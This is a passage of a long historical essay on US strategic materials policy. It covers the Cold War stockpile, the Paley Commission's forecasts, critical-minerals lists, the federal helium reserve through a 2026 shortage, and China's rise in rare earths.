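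In 1958 planners cut the assumed length of a war from five years to three because they expected a nuclear war to be brief. That change alone immediately made most of the stockpile surplus on paper. In 1962 President Kennedy said he was astonished by the stockpile's size.

The goals then rose and fell, mainly because officials kept changing their minds about the next war. In 1973 Congress and the Nixon administration planned for one year of war with imports still arriving, and sold about $2 billion of materials. President Ford restored the three-year war in 1976. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, later compared four proposed goals at January 1991 prices: more than $16 billion in 1979, about $600 million in 1985, over $5 billion in 1991 and $3.3 billion in 1992. The 1985 figure excluded the plan's supplementary reserve of $4.8 billion. Even with that reserve included,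 the proposed goal fell by two-thirds in six years.

The kind of war that planners prepared for never came. During the Korean War the government released about $60 million of materials, a small fraction of what it was spending to buy more. The stockpile was more useful in smaller disruptions. It eased the loss of Rhodesian chromium when the United States joined sanctions against the white minority government there, and it supplied defence factories with nickel in 1969 when strikes closed the two largest producers. Congress later barred the President from releasing materials for economic reasons, which ruled out some of these uses.

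The end of the Cold War removed the case for stockpiling for a three-year global war. Between 1992 and 2006 the government sold $6.1 billion of materials from the stockpile, including its only rare earth, yttrium. Congress assigned some of the proceeds to hospital insurance, military pay and the World War II Memorial, so it had budgetary reasons to keep selling. By May 2007 the stockpile held 28 materials worth about $1.1 billion. When the army urgently needed armour steel for vehicles in Iraq that year, the National Research Council doubted that the stockpile could help.

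Selling the tannin and mica was clearly right, but selling the antimony proved to be a mistake within a generation. The United States sold off its antimony in the 1990s and early 2000s. China banned exports of the metal to the United States in late 2024, and in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract to buy up to $245 million of it. China has since suspended the ban.

| Bet | Need test | Scarcity test | Control test | Years it held |
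|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve under the 1939 law | Passed | Passed | Partly passed: too small, but the military drew on six materials | 1942 to 1944 |
| Cold War stockpile | Passed for most metals, failed for many other materials | Mixed | Unclear: no long war came, but it helped in smaller disruptions | 1946 to about 1990 |
| Sale after the Cold War | Passed for obsolete materials, failed for metals such as antimony | Held until China dominated supply | Passed at first, then failed | 1992 to about 2010 |

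### The Paley Commission's forecasts for 1975

The Korean War price rise also led to one of the most careful long-range forecasts of raw materials commissioned by any government. In January 1951 President Truman appointed a commission under William Paley, the head of the broadcaster CBS, to study the country's needs over the next quarter-century. In its report of June 1952, the commission expected demand to grow strongly. It thought there would be enough of many materials at existing prices, and that others would cost more as producers turned to poorer or more distant sources, but it did not predict that any would run out.

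The commission forecast demand by projecting economic growth and estimating how much of each material the economy would use. It allowed for substitution already under way and assumed that relative prices would not change. *Resource Needs Revisited* (Cooper 1975) compared the projections for 1975 with American consumption in 1972. Cooper chose 1972 because panic buying and then a recession distorted the following years, and because the commission had said that "1975" meant some time in the 1970s.

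| Projection compared with actual use | Minerals |
|---|---|
| More than 50% too high | Magnesium (239%), cobalt (160%), titanium (122%), chromium (72%), antimony (71%), tin (57%) |
| 20 to 50% too high | Coal (45%), lead (33%), nickel (26%) |
| Up to 20% too high | Zinc (19%), tungsten (17%), mercury (16%), molybdenum (12%), pig iron (12%), copper (9%), sulfur (7%), manganese (6%) |
| Up to 20% too low | Fluorspar (9%), petroleum (12%), aluminium (19%), phosphate (19%) |
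| More than 20% too low | Potash (25%), natural gas (37%), platinum (59%) |

The commission's forecasts were too high for 17 of the 24 minerals, with an average error of 46 percent. A few very large errors raise that average, and the median error is about 22 percent, which is respectable for such a long forecast. But the commission also underestimated economic growth, expecting the economy to double when it grew by 123 percent. With the correct growth rate, its method would have given even higher forecasts for most minerals.

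The projections were too high for all seven minerals that appear both in this comparison and on the strategic list of 1940. Officials had worried most about the supply of these materials, and American industry grew while using less of them than expected.

Cooper tested whether higher prices had discouraged use. The projections were too high for nine of the twelve minerals whose prices rose faster than wholesale prices in general. But the relationship was weak, and the errors for eleven minerals were in the opposite direction from what their price changes would predict. Recycling does not explain the errors either, because scrap recovery fell short of the projections for all six metals he could check. He concluded that the commission's main mistake was to ignore technical change beyond what was known in 1950, including new substitutes and more efficient production.

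The commission made the opposite error about the rest of the non-communist world. Other economies grew much faster than it expected, so its demand projections were too low for eleven of fifteen products. A government that used these projections to judge competition for ore would have underestimated its rivals' needs.

Early checks on the Paley Report's forecast were misleading. Rice (1959), in *Paley Report Series-No. 2*, reported that use of light metals was already more than 20 percent ahead of expectations in 1956. In 1972 this was still true of aluminium, but the United States was using less than a third of the magnesium projected. Another article in the series found that domestic figures for copper, lead and zinc were lower in 1957 than in 1950, yet the copper projection turned out to be one of the most accurate.

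Later forecasters did no better. *Nonfuel Minerals Projections* found that projections of world consumption in 2000 for eight minerals differed from the actual figures by between 43 percent, for nickel, and 229 percent, for potash. Potash was one of the few minerals for which the Paley Commission had projected too little.

### The argument for private stockpiles

If officials forecast both wars and materials badly, perhaps they should leave stockpiling to people who risk their own money. Dresch (1984), in *U.S. Strategic Stockpile Policy*, a working paper from an international research institute in Austria, made this case. A speculator who buys tungsten in peacetime makes a large profit if war comes and a small loss if it does not. Competing speculators will keep buying until, apart from storage costs:

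price now × (1 + interest rate) = (chance of war × price in war) + (chance of peace × price in peace)

A hypothetical metal costs $100 now and would cost the same next year in peace. The interest rate is 5 percent and the chance of war is 10 percent. If nobody stored any, the wartime price would be $300. A unit bought now would then be worth $120 on average next year, more than the $105 it costs with interest, so speculators buy. Each unit they store lowers the wartime price, and they stop when that price falls to $150, because a stored unit is then worth $105 on average.

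If the government builds a reserve that would reduce the wartime price to $120, the expected value drops to $102, and private holders have no reason to keep any of the metal. A smaller public reserve would replace private stocks without adding to the total. Dresch argued that the government could raise the total only by buying so much that it drove out the speculators. He also feared that a very large reserve would hide the cost of a war from voters and encourage a reckless foreign policy.

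His argument depends on speculators expecting to collect the wartime price. Dresch admitted that they would hold nothing if they expected price controls, rationing or confiscation, and that even a constitutional guarantee might not reassure them. American history gave them good reason to doubt that they would get that price. The government set ceiling prices for copper, lead and zinc in 1942. During the Korean War it banned hoarding for resale above market prices, and then froze prices throughout the economy.

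The usual reply is that companies store too little because of the externality Ding and Dafoe describe. This is a strong objection to relying on the companies that use a material, and tyre makers did hold only small stocks before 1942. It is a weaker objection to relying on speculators, who can charge the army whatever the metal is worth to it. Even speculators, though, would not be paid for deterring an embargo, because successful deterrence keeps prices low. Dresch explains convincingly how public stocks displace private ones, and the record of the American stockpile supports his low opinion of official management. But governments rarely let prices rise freely in a major war, so his alternative would probably leave a country with too little in store.

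### How much the lists change

Since 2011 governments have relied more on published lists, which they calculate from trade and production data. The European Commission gives each material two scores. The score for economic importance adds up the value of the industries that use the material and is lower if the material has substitutes. The score for supply risk rises if a few badly governed countries dominate production and falls with recycling and substitution. Since 2017 a material has normally qualified for the list if it scores at least 2.8 for importance and 1 for supply risk.

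For the American list of 2022, the U.S. Geological Survey, a federal research agency, scored each mineral from 0 to 1 on three factors and took the cube root of their product:

supply risk = ∛(disruption potential × trade exposure × economic vulnerability)

A mineral generally qualified if its result was at least 0.4 or if the country relied on a single domestic producer. A mineral with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would have a result of 0.43. If a new American mine cut its trade exposure from 0.5 to 0.25, the result would fall to 0.34, below the threshold, even if industry still needed just as much of the mineral.

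In 2025 the agency replaced this formula with an economic model. It simulated more than 1,200 disruptions to the supply of 84 minerals, estimated the damage to 402 industries, and weighted each loss by the probability of the disruption. Both governments also listed minerals that their calculations had not selected. The European Union included copper and nickel in 2023 although neither met the supply-risk threshold, and American officials added several minerals to the 2025 list after public comments and advice from other departments.

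| List | Total | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2018 | 35 | | |
| US 2022 | 50 | Nickel, zinc | Helium, potash, rhenium, strontium, uranium |
| US 2025 | 60 | Boron, copper, lead, metallurgical coal, phosphate, potash, rhenium, silicon, silver, uranium | None |
| EU 2011 | 14 | | |
| EU 2014 | 20 | Borates, chromium, coking coal, magnesite, phosphate rock, silicon metal | Tantalum |
| EU 2017 | 27 | Baryte, bismuth, hafnium, helium, natural rubber, phosphorus, scandium, tantalum, vanadium | Chromium, magnesite |
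| EU 2020 | 30 | Bauxite, lithium, strontium, titanium | Helium |
| EU 2023 | 34 | Arsenic, copper, feldspar, helium, manganese, nickel | Indium, natural rubber |

The totals overstate how much the lists grew. In 2022 the United States began to count fifteen rare earths and five platinum-group metals separately. Under the 2018 method, the American list would have shrunk from 35 entries to 32 in 2022, then grown to 42 in 2025. The European total for 2014 also includes one extra entry because the Commission split the rare earths into two groups.

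Across both sets of lists, officials made 37 additions and 11 removals. They reversed five of the removals at the next revision: tantalum and helium in Europe, and potash, rhenium and uranium in the United States. Thirteen of the fourteen materials on the first European list were on the 2023 version, which became law in 2024 and is due for review by May 2027.

This stability is weak evidence that the lists are accurate. Adding a mineral pleases its producers and puts little burden on the government, while removing one exposes officials to blame if a shortage follows. Some reversals came from new methods or legal definitions rather than changes in the market. The scores describe recent production and trade, as Groves's figure of 97 percent did, and do not forecast the future.

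### Listing technologies in the 1980s

American officials had more trouble with the lists of critical technologies they drew up in the 1980s, when they feared Japan was overtaking the United States. Besides the false alarm over machine tools and the failure to flag Avtex's rayon fibre, Ding and Dafoe found problems in how the lists were compiled. The government's National Critical Technologies Panel set no criteria for what counted as critical and left the choice to its thirteen members.

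The way the government classified goods could even create the appearance of a crisis. The Department of Commerce reported a trade deficit in high-technology industries, which led to a series of commissions. The department had counted cash registers and scales as high technology because they belonged to the same industry as computers. When analysts counted by product instead of by industry, the $17 billion deficit for 1985–1988 became a $3.5 billion surplus.

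The Pentagon correctly listed software as an important technology but did not deal with the reason it needed attention, which was that no single service would pay for a standard that mainly helped the others. The armed services were using some 400 programming languages and variants, and an attempt to impose a common language, Ada, had little money and met fierce resistance. The air force sent nobody to a conference on standardising software, although it was developing a fighter that depended on one of the largest military computer programs of the time.

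The government did better with supercomputers, which it protected more actively than steel. Supercomputer makers built on experience from each generation of machines, so a lost lead would have been hard to recover.

### Stockpile policy in 2026

The United States is now rebuilding its reserves. In July 2025 Congress provided $2 billion for the National Defense Stockpile, more than the stockpile's contents were worth in 2007. The Department of Defense's *DOD Establishes Strategic and Critical Materials Board of Directors* announced a new board to advise the Pentagon on managing the stockpile.

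In February 2026 the Trump administration added a second reserve, Project Vault, intended mainly for civilian manufacturers. The government's Export-Import Bank is lending it up to $10 billion, and private investors are contributing nearly $2 billion. Manufacturers tell the project which materials they need, agree to buy them at a set price and pay the storage and interest costs. They can draw on their share during a disruption. This is a compromise between the positions of Dresch and his critics, because the companies decide what to store and pay to keep it, while the government lends money they might not otherwise borrow.

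It makes sense for the stockpile to serve civilian industry, which uses far more of most materials than the military does. Collins and Michot Foss (2025), in *Critical Minerals and Materials Geoeconomics*, note that even at the height of the Vietnam War the military never used more than 7 percent of American copper, and that the military probably accounts for less than 10 percent of world cobalt demand today. They recommend rebuilding stocks of critical minerals to cover at least 12 to 18 months of expected demand.

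They also point out that the United States imports many critical minerals inside finished parts, such as magnets, and no longer makes some of those parts itself. A reserve of the raw metal would not help if the factories that could use it were on the other side of the blockade. Storing the parts costs more, and electronic ones soon become obsolete.

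## Helium, from airships to chip factories, 1917 to 2026

The United States kept most of its strategic materials in warehouses, but it stored helium underground in a gas field near Amarillo, Texas, and passed separate laws for it. For a century, Congress and federal agencies forecast who would need helium and who would supply it. They repeatedly misjudged what people would use it for, while the need kept growing.

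Helium forms as uranium and thorium decay in the ground, and some of it collects in the same rock as natural gas. A few gas fields contain up to 8 percent helium, but most contain only traces. If a company burns the gas without first removing the helium, the helium escapes into the air, where it is so dilute that recovering it costs far more than separating it from natural gas. Helium does not burn, reacts with almost nothing and has the lowest boiling point of any substance, about −269°C.

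### Airships and the export limits

Hydrogen is a cheap lifting gas for airships, but it burns. *The Federal Helium Program* (Mielke, 1996) traces the US government's interest in helium to the First World War, when the army and navy recognised the value of a safer gas. In 1917 they began paying for experimental extraction plants in Texas, but the war ended before any American helium reached the front.

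The Helium Act of 1925 put the federal helium programme under the Bureau of Mines. The law's full title gives national defence and commercial aeronautics as its purposes (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Helium Privatization Act of 1996*, 1996). The law also barred exports without the President's approval. Nearly all the helium then extractable was in the United States, so Congress was betting that airships would matter and that rivals would have to fly theirs with hydrogen.

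The limits did keep helium from Germany. German engineers designed the passenger airship *Hindenburg* for helium but had to fill it with hydrogen, and 36 people died when it burned in New Jersey in May 1937. Congress then relaxed the limits, but in 1938 Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, refused to release helium for the next German airship because he thought it might have military uses.

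Airships mattered much less than Congress had expected. The American navy lost three of its four large rigid airships in bad weather between 1925 and 1935, and aeroplanes soon took over long-distance travel. Smaller navy airships hunted submarines in the Second World War, and the Bureau built four more helium plants to meet wartime demand, but the navy stopped flying airships in 1962. By 1977 lifting gas made up only 3.7 percent of American helium use, according to the General Accounting Office's report *Unique Helium Resources Are Wasting* (1979).

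### The stockpile of the 1960s

By the late 1950s the government wanted helium mainly for pressurising rocket fuel tanks and for nuclear research. *Helium* (Stroup and Shaw, 1985) describes the Bureau of Mines' 1959 forecast. American demand was then about 360 million cubic feet (10 million cubic metres) a year, about three-quarters of it from federal agencies. The Bureau expected annual demand to pass 1 billion cubic feet by 1967 and to approach 2 billion by 2000. It also expected the only known field rich enough to exploit, Hugoton-Panhandle in Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas, to run out of gas by the 1990s. Mining experts told Congress that nearly 4 billion cubic feet of helium was escaping into the air each year.

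Congress responded with the Helium Act Amendments of 1960, which let the Bureau borrow up to $47.5 million a year from the Treasury to buy helium. The Bureau had to charge enough to repay its loans, with interest, within 25 years. Four gas companies signed 22-year contracts and built five extraction plants. The Bureau paid them $11 per thousand cubic feet and pumped most of the helium into the Cliffside gas field near Amarillo.

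The Bureau raised its price to $35 per thousand cubic feet to cover its costs. Federal agencies had been paying $15.50 and commercial buyers $19.50. The higher price attracted seven new private suppliers, which by 1969 were charging $20 to $23 and had more than 45 percent of the market. The Bureau kept its price at $35 and lost all its customers except the federal agencies, which were legally required to buy from it.

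Even the agencies bought less than expected. The Weather Bureau and the Atomic Energy Commission switched to alternatives such as hydrogen and argon. The Defense Department replaced its Atlas missiles, which used helium to pressurise their fuel, with Minuteman missiles, which did not. In 1969 an assistant secretary of the interior told Congress that planners had thought helium was irreplaceable in all its uses, when it was irreplaceable only in some, such as reaching the lowest temperatures. Olson had made the same point about wartime shortages.

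In 1969 the Bureau, still hoping for large orders from NASA, forecast that federal agencies would use 47 billion cubic feet of helium between 1970 and 2000, 42 billion of it by NASA. Two years later, after cuts to the space programme, it reduced the forecast to 7 billion. Federal use in the 1980s was about 265 million cubic feet a year, slightly below the 1959 level, so the lower forecast was much closer.

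Supply also grew faster than expected. In 1961 companies discovered a very large helium-bearing gas field at Riley Ridge in Wyoming, and new technology made it practical to extract helium from gas that contained less of it. In 1973 the government cancelled its purchase contracts about nine years early, with roughly 34 billion cubic feet of helium in storage. The suppliers sued, and Mielke notes that most private extraction plants stood idle during the years of litigation.

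The Bureau had borrowed $252 million. Planners had expected to pay 3.75 percent interest, but rates rose well above that, and the Bureau sold too little helium to keep up with the interest. By 1985 it owed about $790 million. By 1996 the debt was $1.4 billion and interest was adding more than $66 million a year, while the Bureau was repaying about $9 million, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The government owed this money to itself, since the Interior Department's creditor was the Treasury, but the interest is still a rough measure of what taxpayers' money could have earned elsewhere.

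The 1959 forecast was much too high for two decades and then too low. American demand did not reach 1 billion cubic feet a year until 1978, eleven years later than forecast. By 1996 it was about 2.6 billion, well above the forecast for 2000. Nearly all the growth came from private buyers, whom the 1960 law had not been meant to supply.

### A warning in 1979 and a rebuttal in 1985

Two assessments, six years apart, reached opposite conclusions about whether the country should save more helium.

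In March 1979 GAO warned that about 13 billion cubic feet of helium was escaping each year and that natural gas, the only cheap source, might be scarce after 2020. Nuclear fusion reactors, superconducting power lines and magnetic energy storage could together need up to 5 billion cubic feet of helium a year by 2030, and the government was spending more than $300 million on them in 1979. If the gas fields ran out, users would have to extract helium from the air at $2,000 or more per thousand cubic feet, about 160 times the usual cost.

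GAO urged Congress to make someone responsible for the whole nation's helium, not just the federal agencies' share. It wanted companies that leased federal land to extract the helium they found, and it proposed removing the taxes and legal obstacles that discouraged private storage. It said the government should buy more helium only if those steps were not enough. GAO acknowledged that prospectors might find more helium and that the new technologies might fail. The Interior Department strongly disagreed with GAO's analysis.

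Stroup and Shaw argued in 1985 that the government had far too much helium. The reserve could supply federal agencies for 140 years at their current rate of use, and the money in it could have earned more elsewhere. In their example, $100 of helium might be worth $500 in fifty years, while $100 invested at 10 percent a year would grow to $11,700. They argued that if helium became scarce, its price would rise, and people would find substitutes and new sources. Speculators would also store it in the hope of a profit, as Dresch had argued for other materials a year earlier.

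Stroup and Shaw thought officials would correct mistakes more slowly than investors, who would be losing their own money. The glut was obvious by the late 1960s, but the Bureau of Mines kept buying until 1973. Federal rules caused some of the waste, because companies leasing gas at Riley Ridge had no right to sell the helium in it and would have to release it if the Bureau did not take it. They wanted the government to change those rules and sell its helium, keeping at most enough for an emergency.

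GAO was wrong about natural gas, and the United States now produces more of it than any other country. Fusion and superconducting power lines have not created the demand GAO feared either. Its list of helium uses for 1977 put medicine at 0.4 percent and did not include chipmaking. Hospitals later became major buyers because liquid helium cools the magnets in MRI scanners.

Prices support Stroup and Shaw's view that storing helium was a poor investment. The $20 to $23 that private suppliers charged in 1969 is worth about $175 to $200 in 2025 money. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) estimates a base price of $330 for high-purity helium in 2025, before surcharges. After inflation, the price rose about 1 percent a year, less than most long-term investments earn. Their argument is less convincing about insurance, because an emergency reserve can be worth having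 even if it loses money in most years.

### The sale law of 1996

By the 1990s private companies refined about 90 percent of American helium. GAO's *Mineral Resources* (1993) reported that these companies could meet federal needs without the Bureau of Mines, and that the stored helium would last until 2070 at the rate the government was then using it. The House voted 411 to 10 to close the Bureau's refining business and sell the reserve, and the Helium Privatization Act became law in October 1996.

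The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources had concluded that selling the reserve would not substantially harm science, medicine, technology or national security. It still asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question to "validate the Committee's findings". The law told the government to begin selling by 2005 and finish by 2015, keeping only 0.6 billion cubic feet.

Congress wanted the sales to pay off the debt, so it based the minimum price on what the programme owed:

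minimum price = debt ÷ helium in storage

Dividing about $1.4 billion by about 32 billion cubic feet gave a price of roughly $43 per thousand cubic feet for crude helium, which still needs purifying. Private sellers were then charging about $32.

The National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, agreed in *The Impact of Selling the Federal Helium Reserve* (2000) that the law would not substantially affect helium users. Long-term contracts obliged refiners to pay for a set amount of cheaper private helium each year, so they had no reason to buy from the government. The Council expected most of the reserve to stay in the ground for another 10 to 15 years.

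It also foresaw that the federal price would eventually become a ceiling. If the market price passed $43, refiners on the government's pipeline would buy federal helium, and private sellers could no longer charge much more. The National Research Council calculated when this would happen at different rates of increase in the private price, after inflation:

| Annual rise in private price | Year it reaches the federal price |
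|---|---|
| 1 percent | Almost 2030 |
| 3 percent | 2010 |
| 5 percent | 2006 |

The Council based its conclusion on the assumptions that demand would grow steadily but more slowly than in the previous decade, no major plant would suddenly close, and nobody would discover new sources. It advised the government to review the industry every five or ten years, or sooner if supply or demand changed sharply.

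In 2010 a new committee of the National Academies concluded that the sale had harmed critical users of helium and was not in the interest of taxpayers or the country. By then, federal helium supplies were equal to half of American demand and almost a third of world demand. The committee found that, with so much federal helium on sale, its price, which was set to repay an old debt, "dominates, if not actually controls" the price of crude helium worldwide. A price that does not respond to demand gives users too little reason to recycle and producers too little reason to invest when supplies tighten. Price rises and shortages most hurt small research groups, whose grants typically gave them a fixed sum for three years.

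The committee also criticised the rule that the government had to sell equal amounts each year. Pressure in a gas reservoir falls as the gas comes out, so the remaining wells deliver less, and other gases mix with what is left. If the government had sold 30 billion cubic feet in ten equal instalments, leaving 0.6 billion at the end, the first instalment would have been about 10 percent of the helium then in the ground, and the last more than 80 percent. The committee found that this schedule cost much more than the alternatives and was more likely to leave large amounts of helium unrecoverable.

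The 2000 study described the price mechanism correctly but predicted that it would probably take longer to have an effect. It also warned that an unexpected change in supply or demand could upset its conclusion. The Senate committee's error is less excusable because it reached its conclusion before commissioning the study.

In its 2010 report, the committee also predicted, wrongly so far, that the United States would become a net importer of helium within 10 to 15 years if the sales continued. The sales did continue, but in 2025 the country still exported almost half of the helium it produced.

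Helium sales paid off the programme's debt in 2013. Under the 1996 law, repayment would have cut off the programme's funding and shut down the reserve while it was still supplying much of the world. Congress passed a new law that October to keep the reserve open, introduce auctions and eventually sell the whole system. At the last auction, in 2018, buyers paid an average of about $280 per thousand cubic feet, more than six times the price Congress had calculated from the debt.

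### A supply that looked secure

The US government dropped helium from its list of critical minerals in 2022. It considered the domestic supply secure, according to *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors* (McDermott and St. John, 2026).

The Energy Department kept a separate list and left helium off for a different reason. According to *Energy Department finalizes critical materials list*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department did not assess materials that factories use to make a product but that do not end up in it. Chipmakers use helium to cool and clean silicon wafers, but finished chips contain none, so the rule excluded it. The department later called helium indispensable to chipmaking.

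In June 2024 the government completed the sale of its helium system to Messer, an industrial gas company. To run the system, Messer also needed the unit that purified helium at Cliffside, which another private company owned. The government's lease on that unit ended in August, and Messer could keep using it only because a court in Amarillo allowed it to, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). The two companies had not reached an agreement by the end of the year.

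Officials were right about domestic supply in a narrow sense. In 2025 the United States produced 81 million cubic metres of helium, 43 percent of the world total, and exported 38 million. But high domestic output does not protect American buyers from a foreign shortage, because producers can sell to whoever pays most.

### The shortage of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and attacked Ras Laffan, the Qatari complex that extracts helium from natural gas. The closure and the attack cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

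DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) reported in March that the shortage could slow chip production worldwide. But Scientific American noted that the market had been in surplus when the war began, which softened the immediate effect. The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix said it had enough stock and varied suppliers. Transport was a more urgent problem because special containers for shipping helium were stuck in Qatar. Fortune (2026) quoted a forecast that the first months, while companies moved the containers, would probably be the worst.

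In April Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports. The same month, an industry consultant said in Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) that other sources could eventually replace more than half of the lost supply. South Korea had enough helium in stock to last until at least June.

By the summer, governments and suppliers were preparing for a longer shortage. China was starting a helium reserve, two years after the United States had finished selling its own. *China moves to build helium reserve* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in June that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, would raise its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent. On 10 July, China temporarily banned helium exports. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks in the Middle East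 to ease quickly.

Taiwan was the most exposed of the major buyers. In 2025 it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Chipmakers in Asia turned to American suppliers. By mid-July, customs data showed that the United States had become the leading source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Wang warned against relying on one country again in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026).

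American helium exports had risen 70 percent since the war began, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in October (*美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍*, 2026). If exports stayed that high for a year, they would reach about 65 million cubic metres. With output at its 2025 level, that would leave about 16 million for American users, down from 43 million in 2025. Some suppliers were drawing on underground stores, which can cover the difference only temporarily. The spot price, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, had tripled over the same period. Helium was trading at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, below an earlier peak of more than $2,000.

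On 23 October the U.S. Department of Energy designated helium a critical material, saying that many critical applications had no viable substitute for it and that world demand was growing faster than production. The designation makes more federal financing available to producers and commits the government to closer monitoring. It does not create a new reserve, and it cannot quickly remove the limits on refining and permitting that hold down American output.

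No chip plant is known to have closed for lack of helium. In Marketplace's report of 6 November, the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any company shutting one down. She could have missed one, but a major closure would be difficult to hide. Some manufacturers did have trouble getting helium. Polar Semiconductor, which has a factory in Minnesota, said one of its three suppliers was rationing it.

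Chipmakers account for only an estimated 10 to 15 percent of world helium demand, according to *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026). Because helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, chipmakers can usually outbid other buyers, including party balloon sellers. This probably explains much of why chip production continued, along with the initial surplus, existing stocks and American exports.

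The shortage continued into the autumn. Qatar had resumed some production and a few ships were again passing through the strait, but far less helium was leaving the Gulf than before the war. Estimates for full repairs ranged from three to five years.

### Would the old reserve have helped?

In 2000 the government owned 30.5 billion cubic feet of helium, or about 850 million cubic metres. World output in 2025 was about 188 million cubic metres, so a 30 percent loss is roughly 56 million cubic metres a year. The old reserve held enough to replace that loss for 15 years. In 2010 it supplied almost a third of world demand, so it could also deliver helium at about the necessary rate, at least while the reservoir was fairly full.

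A fifteen-year supply was much more than the country needed, so selling most of the reserve was reasonable. The case for selling the last of it is weaker. The 0.6 billion cubic feet that Congress originally planned to keep would replace the whole Qatari loss for less than four months, or for more than seven if other suppliers made up half. At the 2018 auction price, it was worth about $170 million. The United States could have kept it at a modest cost, although it might have had to block exports to keep the benefit for American users.

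### Scoring the helium forecasts

The last two rows of the table cover decisions to give up control, so their scarcity test is whether supply stayed as plentiful as officials expected.

| Forecast | Need test | Scarcity test | Control test | Years it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925: airships will matter | Failed for airships, passed for helium | Passed: almost no foreign supply | Partly passed: Germany went without, to little military effect | 1925 to about 1945 |
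| 1960: federal demand will grow | Failed for federal use, passed for private use | Failed: new fields and private suppliers | Partly passed: secure supply, but a large debt | 1960 to the late 1960s |
| 1979: energy technologies will need far more helium as gas runs out | Passed, but for other uses | Failed: natural gas stayed plentiful | Not tested: Congress did not adopt the plan | Never |
| 1996: selling the reserve will do no substantial harm | Passed | Failed: shortages from 2006 | Partly passed: sales repaid the debt but distorted prices | 1996 to about 2006 |
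| 2022 and 2024: domestic supply is secure without a reserve | Passed | Passed at home, failed abroad | Unclear: factories kept running, but prices tripled | 2022 to early 2026 |

Helium remained necessary throughout, even though the uses that justified each policy faded or never arrived. Airships disappeared, federal demand stayed flat, and fusion power did not create a large market. New users kept replacing the old ones because nothing else stays liquid at such low temperatures and few gases are as unreactive. Officials who judged future need from current customers did not anticipate these new users. In the 1990s they measured the reserve by how many decades it would last federal agencies, although private buyers were already using about ten times as much helium as those agencies.

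## Rare earths, from a neglected industry to export controls, 1980s to 2026

In the 1990s, while Congress was arranging to sell the helium reserve, the United States sold its government stock of rare earths and let its only large rare earth mine run down. China was building up its own producers in the same years, so the two countries were acting on opposite forecasts. China restricted rare earth exports in 2010 and again in 2025, and the results show fairly well that its forecast was better.

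Rare earths are 17 metals: scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides. The name is misleading, since cerium, the most common, is more abundant in the Earth's crust than copper. But few deposits are rich enough to mine, and each contains many of the elements mixed together.

### Why ore is the easy part

Industry uses the cheapest rare earths, cerium and lanthanum, to polish glass and refine oil, but magnets need different ones. In the early 1980s General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo Special Metals each developed a magnet of neodymium, iron and boron, still the strongest on sale. Rare earths make up about 30 percent of the magnet's weight, mostly neodymium and the similar metal praseodymium. These magnets allow motors to be small and light, but they weaken as they get hot, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium to magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

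The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements in National Defense* divides production into five stages. Companies mine the ore, separate it into individual oxides, refine the oxides into metals, mix the metals into alloys, and make the alloys into magnets or other parts.

Rare earths are hard to separate because they are so alike chemically. A plant dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an oily liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. It then lets the two liquids settle, draws one off and repeats the process. If each round multiplies the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium by 1.5, a mixture that starts with equal amounts reaches about 985 to 1 after 17 rounds, which is 99.9 percent pure neodymium. A real plant needs hundreds of tanks because it has to separate many elements and send part of the liquid back through earlier tanks.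 It also has to dispose of acid and often of radioactive thorium.

Magnet makers then grind the alloy to a fine powder, press it in a magnetic field and bake it, without letting it catch fire or oxidise. All this takes skill that a country can lose within a few years of closing its factories. Ores also differ in which rare earths they contain. Most dysprosium and terbium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, and the ore at the Mountain Pass mine in California contains very little of either.

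### China's support for the industry

China's largest deposit, Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, is also an iron mine, so the steel industry covered part of the cost of extracting its rare earths. In the 1970s the chemist Xu Guangxian worked out how to design separation plants by calculation instead of trial and error, and taught the method to engineers from factories around the country. The government began refunding taxes on rare earth exports in 1985 and included advanced materials in its main research programme in 1986. In 1990 it declared rare earths a protected strategic mineral. Foreign companies could no longer mine them and could separate them only in partnership with Chinese firms. Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, reportedly said in 1992 that the Middle East had oil and China had rare earths.

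Chinese production rose 39 percent in 1994, to 30,650 tonnes, according to Hedrick's *Rare Earths*, the U.S. Bureau of Mines' review of that year. In 1995 two Chinese state-linked companies joined an American investor in buying Magnequench, General Motors' magnet business. By the mid-2000s its American factories had closed and production had moved to China.

Foresight explains only part of China's dominance in rare earths. The central government correctly forecast that the materials would matter, and it supported research for decades before there was much profit in it. Cheap labour and weak environmental enforcement explain much of the rest. Hundreds of small producers, many of them illegal, undercut one another and poisoned land and water, and local officials protected them. Beijing introduced export quotas in 1999 partly because the country was selling its rare earths so cheaply.

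### The American withdrawal

Mountain Pass was the world's dominant source of rare earths from the mid-1960s through the 1980s. In 1994 it still produced 20,664 tonnes, about a third of the world total of 64,500 tonnes reported by the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS).

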